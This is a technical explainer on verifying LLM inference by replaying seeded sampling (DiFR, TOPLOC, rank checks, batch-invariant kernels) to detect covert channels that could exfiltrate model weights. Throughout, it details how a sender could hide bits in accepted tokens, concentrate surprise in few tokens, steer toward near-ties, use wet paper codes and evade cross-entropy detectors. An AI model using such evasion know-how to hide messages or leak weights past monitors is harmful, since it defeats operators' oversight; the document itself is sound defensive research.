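The larger the noise width, the more often a sender can choose between tokens that would pass the audit. With u = 0.45, for example, "big" scores about 0.000003 at a width of 0.01, but 0.18 at a width of 0.05. If the width is too small, however, the audit flags honestly sampled tokens.

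The verifier flags tokens whose score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, Rinberg and colleagues generated honest responses to 500 prompts and scored their roughly 250,000 tokens. A threshold at the 1st percentile of these scores flags about 1 percent of honest tokens.

Rare tokens can fail even when the draw clearly selects them. At a noise width of 0.01, a token with probability 0.001 has an interval a tenth as wide as the noise. Its score is at most 0.04, reached when u is exactly in the middle of the interval (own calculation), so a threshold of 0.05 would always reject it. An auditor should therefore include rare tokens when testing a threshold.

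The verifier also has to put the tokens on the line in the same order as the server, or it will compute the wrong intervals even when its probabilities are correct. The order affects which tokens pass together, because these are neighbours on the line and need not be similar in meaning.

### Scoring a Gumbel-max draw

For Gumbel-max, the method is called Token-DiFR. The verifier recreates the noise value g_i for each token from the seed and adds it, multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's raw score z_i:

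s_i = z_i + T × g_i

This gives the same winner as adding the noise to the log probability. The basic score is the margin by which the logged token t lost:

Δ = max_i s_i − s_t

The margin is zero if the logged token is the verifier's own choice, small after a near-tie, and large if the token had no realistic chance of winning. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes the logged token, the margin is infinite. *DiFR* caps very large margins before averaging them, so a few extreme values don't dominate the result.

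A quick way to turn the margin into a likelihood is to compute Φ(−Δ/σ). Since σ is measured on the scale of the raw scores, a value that suits this sampler can't simply be reused for the inverse transform.

Rinberg and colleagues use a fuller estimate. They assume that the server's raw score for each token equals the verifier's plus a small independent error. The logged token wins if no rival's error is large enough to push it ahead. The algorithm draws a possible error x for the logged token, computes the chance that each rival stays behind, and multiplies these chances together. It repeats this for many values of x and takes the average:

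score = average over x of Π_{i ≠ t} F(x + s_t − s_i)

F(y) is the probability that a competing token's error is below y. Only the strongest competing tokens matter, so the software can skip most of the vocabulary.

The algorithm also allows for rival tokens that noise pushes below the filter's cut-off. The printed version sets this cut-off to the lowest score among the tokens that fail the filter, which would be the lowest in the whole vocabulary and make the step useless. An implementation should instead use the lowest score among the tokens that pass.

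In the earlier four-token example, C won with a sum of −0.08 and A came second with −0.59. If the log contained A, the margin would be 0.51. That is more than six times a noise width of 0.08, one of the values that *DiFR* tested, so A would fail. If the noise value for C had been 1.5 instead of 2.0, C would still have won, but by only 0.014. The quick formula would then give C a score of 0.50 and A a score of 0.43, while the fuller estimate would give 0.55 and 0.45 (own calculations). Both tokens would pass under either method.

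For other samplers, which may not have a convenient formula, *DiFR* suggests running the server's own sampling code perhaps 1,000 times with the same seed, adding new random errors to the raw scores each time, and counting how often the logged token comes out. This works with any sampler, but 1,000 runs can't distinguish a likelihood of one in ten thousand from zero.

### What the scores detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts, using temperature 1, top-k 50 and top-p 0.95. The honest runs covered two types of graphics processor, different ways of splitting the model across processors, and two software packages. In other runs, they deliberately changed one setting at a time.

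One of these changes was 4-bit quantization, which stores each of the model's weights with 4 bits instead of 16. It makes the model cheaper to run, and a provider might do it without telling customers. Other runs used an 8-bit cache of intermediate results, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed.

The verifier averaged the scores over batches of tokens. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered batch a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

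| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

*DiFR*'s main result is detecting 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That figure averages over all possible false alarm rates. When the detector may raise false alarms on at most 1 percent of honest batches, the corresponding value is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

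The wrong-seed column matters more for hidden messages, because a sender who replaces the random numbers with encrypted bits looks to the verifier just like a server with the wrong seed. The detector separates wrong-seed batches almost perfectly after 100 tokens, so a single short answer would be enough to expose a sender who uses the full token-choice channel.

A patient sender would change fewer tokens. The closest test of this simulated a bug that, for 1 percent of tokens, ignored the probabilities and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. The average score revealed the bug on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because averaging hid the few bad tokens in the normal variation in the other tokens' scores.

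*DiFR* recovers the signal by setting scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero, capping the rest at the 99.999th, and then taking the average. With 10,000 tokens, the AUC rises to 1.0. But a sender who freely chooses between two tokens once every 100 tokens has sent up to 100 bits by then (own calculation). None of the tests included a sender who chooses only from the accepted set, so they don't show how much such a sender could hide.

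No single way of combining scores is best. Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker might spread a message across one user's responses, the first tokens sent to many users, or everything generated on one processor. Averaging over the wrong group would weaken the evidence. An operator can store the individual scores and combine them in several ways, which takes little computation once the replay is done.

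### Adding a rank check

The Gumbel-max score has a fault that matters when an operator wants very few false alarms. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens received the most suspicious score possible, the same score as many tokens that the model would almost never choose.

At that rate, about 39 percent of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one such token (own calculation, assuming they occur independently). Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to admit these tokens also admits the implausible ones tied with them, which make up most of the vocabulary.

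The filters may be part of the cause. *DiFR* reports that when this model ran on different hardware from the verifier, the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removed about 0.11 percent of honest tokens. A token near the cut-off can pass the filter on one machine and fail on another, even if its probability barely differs between the two.

To repair the fault, Rinberg and colleagues add a check of the token's rank by raw score, before temperature, filtering or Gumbel noise. Most honest tokens rank near the top, even those with a bad likelihood score. Each token then falls into one of three classes:

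| Class | Likelihood score | Rank by raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Within the top R |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top R |

The main results use R = 8. In the earlier example with u = 0.2, "big" would be suspicious because the draw doesn't support it but the model ranks it second. A word ranked 3,000th would be dangerous. The operator can block dangerous tokens immediately and let a few suspicious ones through, since a choice among eight tokens carries at most 3 bits instead of 17.2.

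The rank check doesn't use the seed, so a sender can pass it by choosing plausible words. It limits the damage each suspicious token can do, but the operator still has to limit how many there are. The main results include only settings that put fewer than 0.5 percent of tokens in the suspicious class. On the 30-billion-parameter model, adding a rank limit consistently gave a better balance between false alarms and possible leakage than the likelihood score alone.

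### Why activation fingerprints don't check the draw

Some verification methods compare the model's activations (its internal numbers) instead of its choice of tokens. In *TOPLOC*, the server records the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden state once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. The last hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model computes the token scores. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and checks that it gets nearly the same values.

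A fingerprint made of large activation values is a good test of which model processed the text, because rounding affects large values less than it affects small ones. Ong and colleagues used it to detect every substituted model and every altered prompt in their experiments, with no false alarms when the hardware changed.

However, the fingerprint can't show how the server chose the tokens. In the earlier choice between "large", "big" and "huge", the hidden state that produces the probabilities depends only on the text so far, so it is the same whichever word the server picks. If a sender picks "huge" to encode a message, the next hidden state will reflect "huge". The verifier reads "huge" in the log and computes the same state, so all the fingerprints match even though sampling with the seed would have produced a different word.

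Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could write the whole response with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text to get valid fingerprints and pass the check. They say that closing this gap would require inspecting the sampling step, which they leave to future work.

*DiFR* has its own fingerprint method, Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations with a shared random projection. It can detect 4-bit quantization from as few as two tokens, far fewer than Token-DiFR needs. But it does not use the sampling seed and has the same gap, so an operator who wants its sensitivity should run it alongside Token-DiFR.

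### Why tests of the output distribution miss hidden messages

Other methods compare a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model. Rinberg and colleagues describe two: one measures the difference between the two sets of outputs, and the other checks whether the service's outputs rank as expected among the trusted copy's. These tests can reveal a substituted model without access to the seed, but they can't detect secure steganography, because it leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

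*DiFR* illustrates this with cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the logged tokens, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to each. Using the wrong seed instead of the correct one raised cross-entropy only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B and left it unchanged to two decimal places for the two Qwen models. But the average Token-DiFR margin rose from 0.00 to between 0.27 and 0.51.

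Cross-entropy is also easy to manipulate. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and lowered its temperature to 0.89 to bring its average cross-entropy back towards the normal value. Detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

Cross-entropy is still useful for catching configuration errors. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 that the average Token-DiFR margin missed. Once the verifier has the probabilities, cross-entropy takes almost no extra computation, so an operator can use it as an additional check.

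## Why honest replays differ and how to make them agree

The noise width in the scoring formulas allows for small differences between honest machines, but a larger width gives a sender more room to hide a message. An operator therefore needs to know where numerical noise comes from and how much of it they can remove.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. If the format keeps three, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

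A language model computes many of its intermediate values by adding up thousands of products. The programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor, called kernels, normally add in a fixed order when a model generates text. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. It shows that the main cause of differences between runs is not the processor's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

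The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with how many other people are using the service, which neither the user nor the verifier controls. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

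Replay adds another difference, because the verifier reads the whole response at once. In the attention step, which combines information from earlier tokens, some kernels process stored and new tokens in separate blocks. If each block holds 32 tokens, 80 stored tokens take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, which makes five partial sums. A verifier that reads all 128 tokens together computes four. Different processor types, software versions and ways of splitting the model across processors can also change the order of addition.

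### When a rounding error changes the token

Suppose two tokens share nearly all the probability, with p for one and 1 − p for the other, and noise shifts the gap between their raw scores by a small amount δ. At temperature T, the chance that the sampler picks a different token is roughly

p(1 − p) × δ / T

This holds for both the inverse transform and Gumbel-max (own calculation). At temperature 1 and with δ = 0.1, the chance that the noise changes the token is 2.5 percent if the tokens are equally likely, but only 0.1 percent if one of them has probability 0.99. Most positions in a chat answer are closer to the second case, so the noise leaves most tokens unchanged.

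Sampling at temperature zero uses no random number, but noise can still reverse the order of the top two tokens. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Replays of mixture-of-experts models are more likely to differ. Some layers in these models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly the same router score, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, so the token passes through different weights. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so other users' requests can affect which experts process a token.

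### How often honest runs disagree

*DiFR* reports that over 98 percent of tokens match under a fixed seed, but its detailed results show that the rate depends on the model and the machine. In the table, the verifier always used vLLM on one H200 processor. The last column gives the margin that only one token in 1,000 exceeded, excluding tokens that the verifier's filters removed.

| Server | Llama 3.1 8B, match | Qwen3-8B, match | Qwen3-30B-A3B, match | Qwen3-30B-A3B, margin |
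|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H200, vLLM | 99% | 99% | nearly 100% | 0.01 |
| Four H200s, vLLM | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0.72 |
| One A100, vLLM | 99% | 99% | 97% | 4.02 |
| Four A100s, vLLM | 99% | 99% | 98% | 0.75 |
| One H200, Hugging Face | 99% | 99% | 95% | 5.24 |
| One H200, vLLM, 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% | 3.07 |

Changing the machine barely affects the two 8-billion-parameter models but strongly affects Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model of the three. This fits the routing explanation, although the experiment did not isolate routing from the other differences between the models. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on a single A100, its honest tokens had larger extreme margins than tokens from the 4-bit version. The type of processor can't be the whole reason, because the run on four A100s matched the verifier much more closely.

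Rinberg and colleagues measured noise by generating 1,000 responses to one prompt with the same seed and arranging them in a tree. Each point in the tree is an opening that one or more responses share, and the tree branches where the next token differs. For GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, about 95 percent of points had one continuation, 5 percent had two and 0.2 percent had more. For Llama-3.1-8B on their own vLLM installation, 99.8 percent of points had one continuation.

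These figures measure how often points branch, which is different from a mismatch rate. A point counts as a branch even if only one of the 1,000 responses that reach it departs from the rest, so noise can look more common than it is. It can also look rarer, because a point that only one response reaches can never branch. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the gap between the two systems largely to conditions in a shared service, such as varying load. That is plausible, but the models also differ, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's setup.

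### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration and used it for every size, which was about 20 percent slower than using Nvidia's standard library.

Attention is harder to make consistent because a long text has to be split across several cores. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250, but the number of parts depends on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also stores new tokens with the old ones before it starts, so the parts are the same whether the tokens arrive one at a time or all together.

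With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical, but the server was slower. On one processor running Qwen3-8B, standard vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 with an improved attention kernel, which is still 62 percent longer than standard vLLM (own calculation). The lab had put little work into optimizing this code, so an operator should time current software before deciding that exact replay is too slow.

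An audit needs the probabilities computed during generation to match those from a later pass over the finished text, not just those from another generation run. The lab came closest to testing this in a reinforcement learning experiment, where one program generated responses and another recomputed their probabilities for training. After the lab modified both programs, they produced identical probabilities for responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

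When replay is exact, the verifier can drop the noise width and treat any mismatch as a fault or an attack. But replay is exact only if both sides use the same model, software and type of processor. The published kernels also don't cover sums that run across several processors, which large models need.

An operator who can't use batch-invariant kernels can still remove much of the noise by running the verifier with the same processor type, number of processors and software as the server. *DiFR* found that with this matched setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest configuration errors on Qwen3-30B-A3B. A company that uses several kinds of machine would need to log which kind produced each response and keep a verifier of each kind.

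Rinberg and colleagues also suggest having the server look for near-ties and settle them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would probably help less than they expect. In the earlier example, "large" ends and "big" begins at 0.495. If the server chooses "big" whenever the random number is within 0.02 of that point, the boundary moves to 0.475, and two machines can disagree there just as easily. The rule also raises the chance of "big" above the probability the model gave it (own calculation).

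### Quantized servers

An honest server that stores its weights with fewer bits still computes different probabilities from the full-precision model. In the *DiFR* experiments, 8-bit weights lowered the match rate to 97 percent for all three models, and 4-bit weights lowered it to 92 or 93 percent. The average margin rose from nearly zero to about 0.01 with 8-bit weights and to 0.04–0.05 with 4-bit weights. Lower precision raises the scores across all of a server's traffic, unlike a rare sampling fault.

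That is useful if the provider promised full precision, but the same evidence is a false alarm if the provider openly serves a 4-bit model. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (ICML 2026) ran into this problem while testing for an attack in which someone builds a model that behaves normally at full precision but turns malicious after quantization, for example by producing insecure code. The tests covered three small models, two 4-bit formats and three kinds of malicious behaviour.

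Token-DiFR flagged honest 4-bit servers as malicious when it compared them with a full-precision reference. Using a 4-bit baseline instead removed all the false alarms, and the test still caught every malicious model.

For a hidden-message audit, the verifier should run the same quantized weights as the server, in the same format. A full-precision verifier with a looser threshold would also avoid the false alarms, but a sender could use the extra tolerance to hide messages. *DiFR* recommends a shortcut with the same problem, which is to set the noise allowance by treating the effect of an 8-bit cache as normal. This is reasonable for checking service quality, but it lowers the match rate to 96 or 97 percent, and that much tolerance is unnecessary when the server and verifier match.

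### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to propose tokens, which speeds up generation by roughly 1.5 to 3 times. In the common version that *DiFR* describes, the server may accept a proposed token even when ordinary sampling with the same seed would have produced a different one.

Suppose the main model gives "large", "big" and "huge" probabilities of 0.495, 0.300 and 0.205, while the draft model gives them 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If the draft model proposes "large", the server accepts it with probability 0.495/0.60, or 0.825. If the server rejects "large", it draws a replacement in proportion to max(q − p, 0), where q is the main model's probability and p is the draft model's. This gives 0.050 for "big" and 0.055 for "huge", so the replacement is "big" 48 percent of the time and "huge" 52 percent. Overall, the server picks each word with the probability the main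 model gave it (own calculation).

A verifier that expects an ordinary draw will give many of these tokens bad scores, much as if the server had used the wrong seed. Replaying both models fixes this if each step uses the right random number, but noise in either model can change the result of the acceptance test. *DiFR* only outlines an algorithm for such a replay, so an operator would have to measure its error rate on honest outputs before relying on it.

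Rinberg and colleagues describe a strict variant of speculative decoding that accepts a draft model's proposed token only if the main model would have generated the same one. This variant is much easier to audit because the draft model affects the speed but not the text, so the verifier can ignore it and replay the response as usual. They warn that other variants accept any token that is likely enough, which gives a sender more tokens to choose from. An operator worried about hidden messages should use the strict variant or turn speculative decoding off.

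### Random-number counters that drift apart

When the server skips a draw that the verifier makes, as can happen with Ollama, the scores look normal up to that position and then look like scores from a wrong seed. Many tokens still match by chance, so the fault can look like unusually heavy noise to an operator who sees only the average score for the whole response.

Plotting the scores by position helps distinguish numerical noise from drift. Noise produces isolated bad scores, while drift produces bad scores from one position to the end. For drift, the operator can shift the verifier's random numbers by one place. If the later tokens match again, a skipped draw is the likely cause.

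A verifier that copies the server's rule for skipping draws can still end up using different random numbers. A rounding error can make the top-p filter keep one token on the server and two on the verifier, so that only the verifier draws. Computing each random number from the seed and the token's position avoids this. For speculative decoding, the computation must also include a label for the number's use, such as "proposal" or "acceptance test", so that rejected proposals don't use up numbers meant for later tokens.

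Servers that process several requests together must also keep each request's random numbers separate. Otherwise, another user's request could change which number the server uses to choose a token. According to *DiFR*, vLLM gives each request its own random number generator.

### Long prompts

A longer prompt makes the sums in the attention step longer, so there are more ways to divide them. Servers may also process a long prompt in chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Each of these can change the order of addition, so honest tokens may get slightly worse scores as the prompt grows.

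Rinberg and colleagues tested three models on prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, with responses of up to 500 tokens. The tradeoff between false alarms and possible leakage got slightly worse as prompts got longer. Splitting the attention computation into fixed-size parts would remove the noise that comes from dividing the sums differently. Without fixed-size parts, an operator should set thresholds using honest responses to prompts of similar length, and collect new measurements before auditing conversations much longer than 12,000 tokens.

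## Counting the bits that accepted tokens can still carry

When numerical noise leaves several tokens in the accepted set, a sender can choose any of them. Counting these choices gives an upper limit on how many bits the sender can hide. This limit applies to a sender who controls the server and knows the seed but can't choose it.

### From accepted tokens to bits

Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens in the accepted set at each position t, written A_t. A sender who has to pick from this set can convey at most log₂ |A_t| bits there, which is nothing for one accepted token, 1 bit for two and 2 bits for four. The limit for the whole response is the sum:

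covert capacity ≤ Σ_t log₂ |A_t|

In the earlier example with "large", "big" and "huge", the position can carry 1 bit when the random number is 0.497 and nothing when it is 0.2. If ten positions in a 500-token response have two accepted tokens and the rest have one, the response has 1,024 acceptable versions, so it can carry 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per token.

No code can exceed this limit, because the receiver learns the message only by telling one acceptable response from another. The limit holds even if the receiver has the model's weights, the prompt and the seed. If replay is exact, every accepted set contains a single token, so the sum is zero.

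The sum depends on which response the sender writes. When the sender swaps one word for another, the model computes new probabilities for everything that follows, and the new text may contain more near-ties. An average over honest responses can therefore underestimate the sum for a sender who steers towards such text.

The prompt matters for the same reason. Suppose a user asks for a long list of random digits and the model gives all ten digits the same probability. An inverse transform sampler has nine boundaries between digits. With a noise width of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.05, two digits pass whenever the random number falls within about 0.016 of a boundary. That happens in 30 percent of draws, so each digit carries 0.3 bits on average. Two equally likely words have only one boundary, so each word carries 0.033 bits on average (own calculations). Rinberg and colleagues say that the size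 of accepted sets on prompts chosen by an attacker is an open empirical question.

The verifier can compute the sum for every response it replays. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down users or processors that produce many suspicious tokens. An operator could also slow down those with high bit counts, which would catch users whose prompts produce many near-ties but no suspicious tokens.

### What a looser threshold costs

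Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but enlarges the accepted sets. The table shows this trade-off for an invented case in which every position is a choice between two equally likely words and the noise is normally distributed with a width of 0.01 (own calculation).

| Threshold | Draws in which both words pass | Bits per token | Honest tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3% | 0.033 | 1 in 2,400 |
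| 0.01 | 4.7% | 0.047 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.2% | 0.062 | 1 in 180,000 |

Going from the top row to the bottom one cuts false alarms by a factor of 75 and doesn't quite double the hidden bits. This favorable tradeoff depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. But honest tokens from a mixture-of-experts model on mismatched hardware sometimes have large errors, and a threshold loose enough to accept them also accepts many more tokens.

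With the rank check, Rinberg and colleagues count log₂ |A_t| bits for a safe token, log₂ R for a suspicious one and log₂ of the vocabulary size for a dangerous one, then average over all tokens. This count leaves out the information carried by the positions of the suspicious tokens.

If the operator tolerates suspicious tokens at 0.5 percent of positions, the ceiling in the main results, and R = 8, then choosing among eight tokens at those positions adds 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 bits per token. But a receiver who knows the seed can also see which positions have a suspicious token, so the sender's choice of positions carries up to h(0.005) = 0.045 bits per token, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a yes/no choice with probability x. The total is up to 0.06 bits per token, four times the original figure of 0.015 (own calculation).

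The omission is easiest to see at R = 1, which Rinberg and colleagues also tested. The formula then assigns zero bits to suspicious tokens, although the sender can still convey information by choosing when to use one.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues state their theoretical limits in terms of a game between an attacker and the verifier:

1. The sender and receiver prepare together and can share secret keys of any length.
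2. A neutral referee draws a random string of n bits, which stands for the model's weights, and a random seed.
3. The sender sees both and writes a response of at most ℓ tokens.
4. The verifier checks the response against the seed. If it flags the response, the attacker loses.
5. The receiver reads the response and tries to name the string. In the basic version, the receiver also gets the seed.

The attacker wins only if the receiver recovers the whole string. A random string can represent the weights because Rinberg and colleagues assume nobody can compress them. The game leaves out the prompt, on the assumption that the attacker has already picked the most useful one.

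A verification policy is (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if, for every seed, it flags an honest response with probability at most α, and if no attacker can win with probability greater than 2^−n + ε, where 2^−n is the chance of a blind guess.

The game covers one response. For a service that sends M responses, Rinberg and colleagues add up the limits for all of them and then add log₂ M bits, which is only 20 bits for a million responses.

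### When the receiver knows the seed

Theorem 5.1 covers the basic game and uses a check on the whole response. The verifier estimates the probability that an honest server with this seed would have produced the response, allowing for numerical noise. It flags the response if its surprise, −log₂ of that probability, exceeds τ bits per token.

A response of ℓ tokens that passes therefore has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). Probabilities sum to one, so at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can pass. There are 2^n possible n-bit strings, so the attacker wins with probability at most 2^(ℓτ) / 2^n. With τ = 0.02 and 500 tokens, at most 1,024 responses can pass, and the attacker gets a 20-bit string through with probability at most 1/1,024 (own calculation).

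Rinberg and colleagues believe that this limit is tight, meaning that a skilled sender could come close to it. The limit applies to the average over the response, so a sender can concentrate the surprise in a few tokens. If 499 tokens are exactly those the seed produces, nearly the whole allowance of 10 bits is left for one token with a likelihood of about 1 in 1,000. A threshold of 0.05 on each token's likelihood would reject that token.

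The theorem also bounds the false alarm rate, the chance of flagging an honest response, by α = |T|^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where |T| is the vocabulary size. Each flagged response has a probability below 2^(−ℓτ), and there are at most |T|^ℓ responses, so the probabilities of all flagged responses add up to at most α.

This bound is correct but too loose to help an operator at any useful threshold. With a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, a 500-token response and τ = 1, it is about 2^8,107, while a probability can't exceed 1. It drops below 1 only when τ exceeds 17.2 bits per token, and at that setting the sender can use the entire vocabulary (own calculation). Because the theorem doesn't limit false alarms at useful thresholds, the operator has to measure them on honest traffic.

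### When the receiver lacks the seed

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover the version in which the receiver doesn't get the seed. They differ in how each random number is made to depend on the preceding text. Theorem 5.2 covers the strict arrangement, in which a trusted system releases the numbers one at a time. Theorem 5.3 covers a looser one, in which the sender computes the numbers, up to a limit proportional to the length of the response.

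A position is free if it has more than one accepted token. Let p be the probability that a position is free, and q the number of accepted tokens at a free position. The worked example uses p = 2 percent and q = 2.

Theorem 5.3 shows that, with high probability, the sender can transmit at most (p + ε) log₂ q bits per token, where ε is a small safety margin. In the example, this is 0.02 bits plus the margin. The proof uses the fact that long responses with an unusually large share of free positions are exponentially rare, so a sender who can examine only a few candidates won't find one.

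A response of ordinary length can have many more free positions than average. At 500 tokens the average is ten, but about 1 in 320 responses has twenty or more (own calculation). A sender who could examine several hundred versions could find one of these and double the capacity, so the operator has to limit the sender's computation.

The basic count also gave 0.02 bits, for a receiver who knows the seed, so hiding the seed from the receiver doesn't change the average in Theorem 5.3. The reason is a steganography technique called wet paper codes, named after a sheet of paper with wet patches. The sender can write only on the dry parts, and the sheet has dried by the time it reaches the receiver, who can't tell which parts the sender was able to use.

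The simplest version uses parity, meaning whether a sum is odd or even. The sender and receiver use a shared key to label every token 0 or 1. The receiver adds up the labels in a block of 50 tokens and reads a 0 if the sum is even and a 1 if it is odd. If the block contains one free position and its two accepted tokens have different labels, the sender picks the token that gives the intended bit. The receiver doesn't need to know where the free position was. Full wet paper codes use many overlapping sums and come close to one bit for each free position with two accepted tokens.

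This works only if the sender knows the rest of the block before choosing. Suppose the free position is the tenth token. To get the right sum, the sender has to know the labels of the 40 tokens that follow. This is harder with a language model than with a fixed sheet of paper, because a different tenth token changes the later probabilities and can move the free positions. The sender has to run the model ahead for each option. So 0.02 bits is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real senders to stay well below it. They also say it isn't clear how to design a scheme for a receiver without the seed, a problem that wet paper codes at least partly address.

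The strict arrangement in Theorem 5.2 prevents the sender from looking ahead, so its limit should be lower. The printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this is 1 − h(0.98), or 0.86 bits per token. That would be 43 times the limit in Theorem 5.3, although the sender has less freedom. Rinberg and colleagues can't have intended this result, since they present Theorem 5.2 as the stronger limit.

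The formula describes a channel that delivers a wrong symbol with probability 1 − p. With two symbols and a 98 percent error rate, the receiver could simply swap every 0 and 1 and have a nearly perfect channel. But the proof describes something else, namely that 98 percent of the tokens are uniformly random from the sender's point of view. A random symbol out of two is still right half the time. The error probability is therefore

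e = (1 − p)(q − 1) / q

which is 0.49 in the example. Using e in place of 1 − p gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token (own calculation). The appendix of the March 2026 version still has the general capacity formula behind the theorem, with the same slip.

| Situation, with 2% of positions free | Bits per token | Bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver knows the seed, basic count | 0.02 | 10 |
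| Receiver lacks the seed, Theorem 5.3 | 0.02 plus a margin | 10 plus a margin |
| Random numbers released one at a time, Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 429 |
| Random numbers released one at a time, corrected | 0.0003 | 0.14 |

The rate drops from 0.02 to 0.0003 bits per token if the sender can't see the later random numbers. The labels of the next 40 tokens are then effectively coin flips to the sender, and the choice at the tenth token no longer controls the sum. The sender can only always favor the label that stands for the message, which raises that label's share from 50 to 51 percent. Even the best code would then need about 3,500 tokens to convey one bit (own calculation).

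The corrected figure isn't a guaranteed upper limit either. It assumes that every fixed token is as unpredictable to the receiver as a coin flip, but a receiver with a copy of the model can predict many tokens in a chat answer and ignore them. If only 30 percent of positions are uncertain and all the free positions are among them, the limit rises to about 0.001 bits per token (own calculation). Rinberg and colleagues consider such a receiver plausible, since an attacker might have trained a small model to imitate the large one on a narrow set of prompts. Even then, releasing the random numbers one at a time would cut the sender's capacity by a factor of about 20.

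### What the experiment measured

Rinberg and colleagues then estimated the accepted sets in practice. They took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used vLLM to generate up to 500 tokens for each. The four models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, all sampled at temperature 1 with top-k 50 and top-p 0.95.

The researchers tested many combinations of noise width, threshold and rank limit. For each one, they computed how many honest tokens the verifier would flag and how many bits the accepted tokens could carry, without simulating an attacker. They kept the combinations that no other combination beat on both measures. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the extractable information fell below 0.5 percent.

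They report two false alarm rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10^−2, or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10^−2 percent, or 1 token in 10,000. The smaller figure is probably the intended one, because a caption for their plots gives the unit of the false alarm axis as percent.

If 1 percent of honest tokens are wrongly classified as "dangerous", over 99 percent of honest 500-token responses would contain at least one such false alarm. At 0.01 percent, about 5 percent would (own calculation, assuming independent errors). If another 0.5 percent of tokens are classified as suspicious, 92 percent of honest responses would contain at least one of those, so an operator can't treat a single suspicious token as evidence of an attack.

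### Two baselines for the reduction

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that a limit of 0.5 percent, or 1/200 of the baseline, would make theft take at least 200 times as long. In their discussion of thresholds, the baseline is log₂ of the vocabulary size, which they round to 16 bits per token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the baseline is 17.2 bits, so the limit is about 0.09 bits per token (own calculation).

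A 500-token response can then carry 43 bits. If no position had more than two accepted tokens, about one position in 12 would have two. The verifier accepts considerably more variation than an honest server produces on matched hardware.

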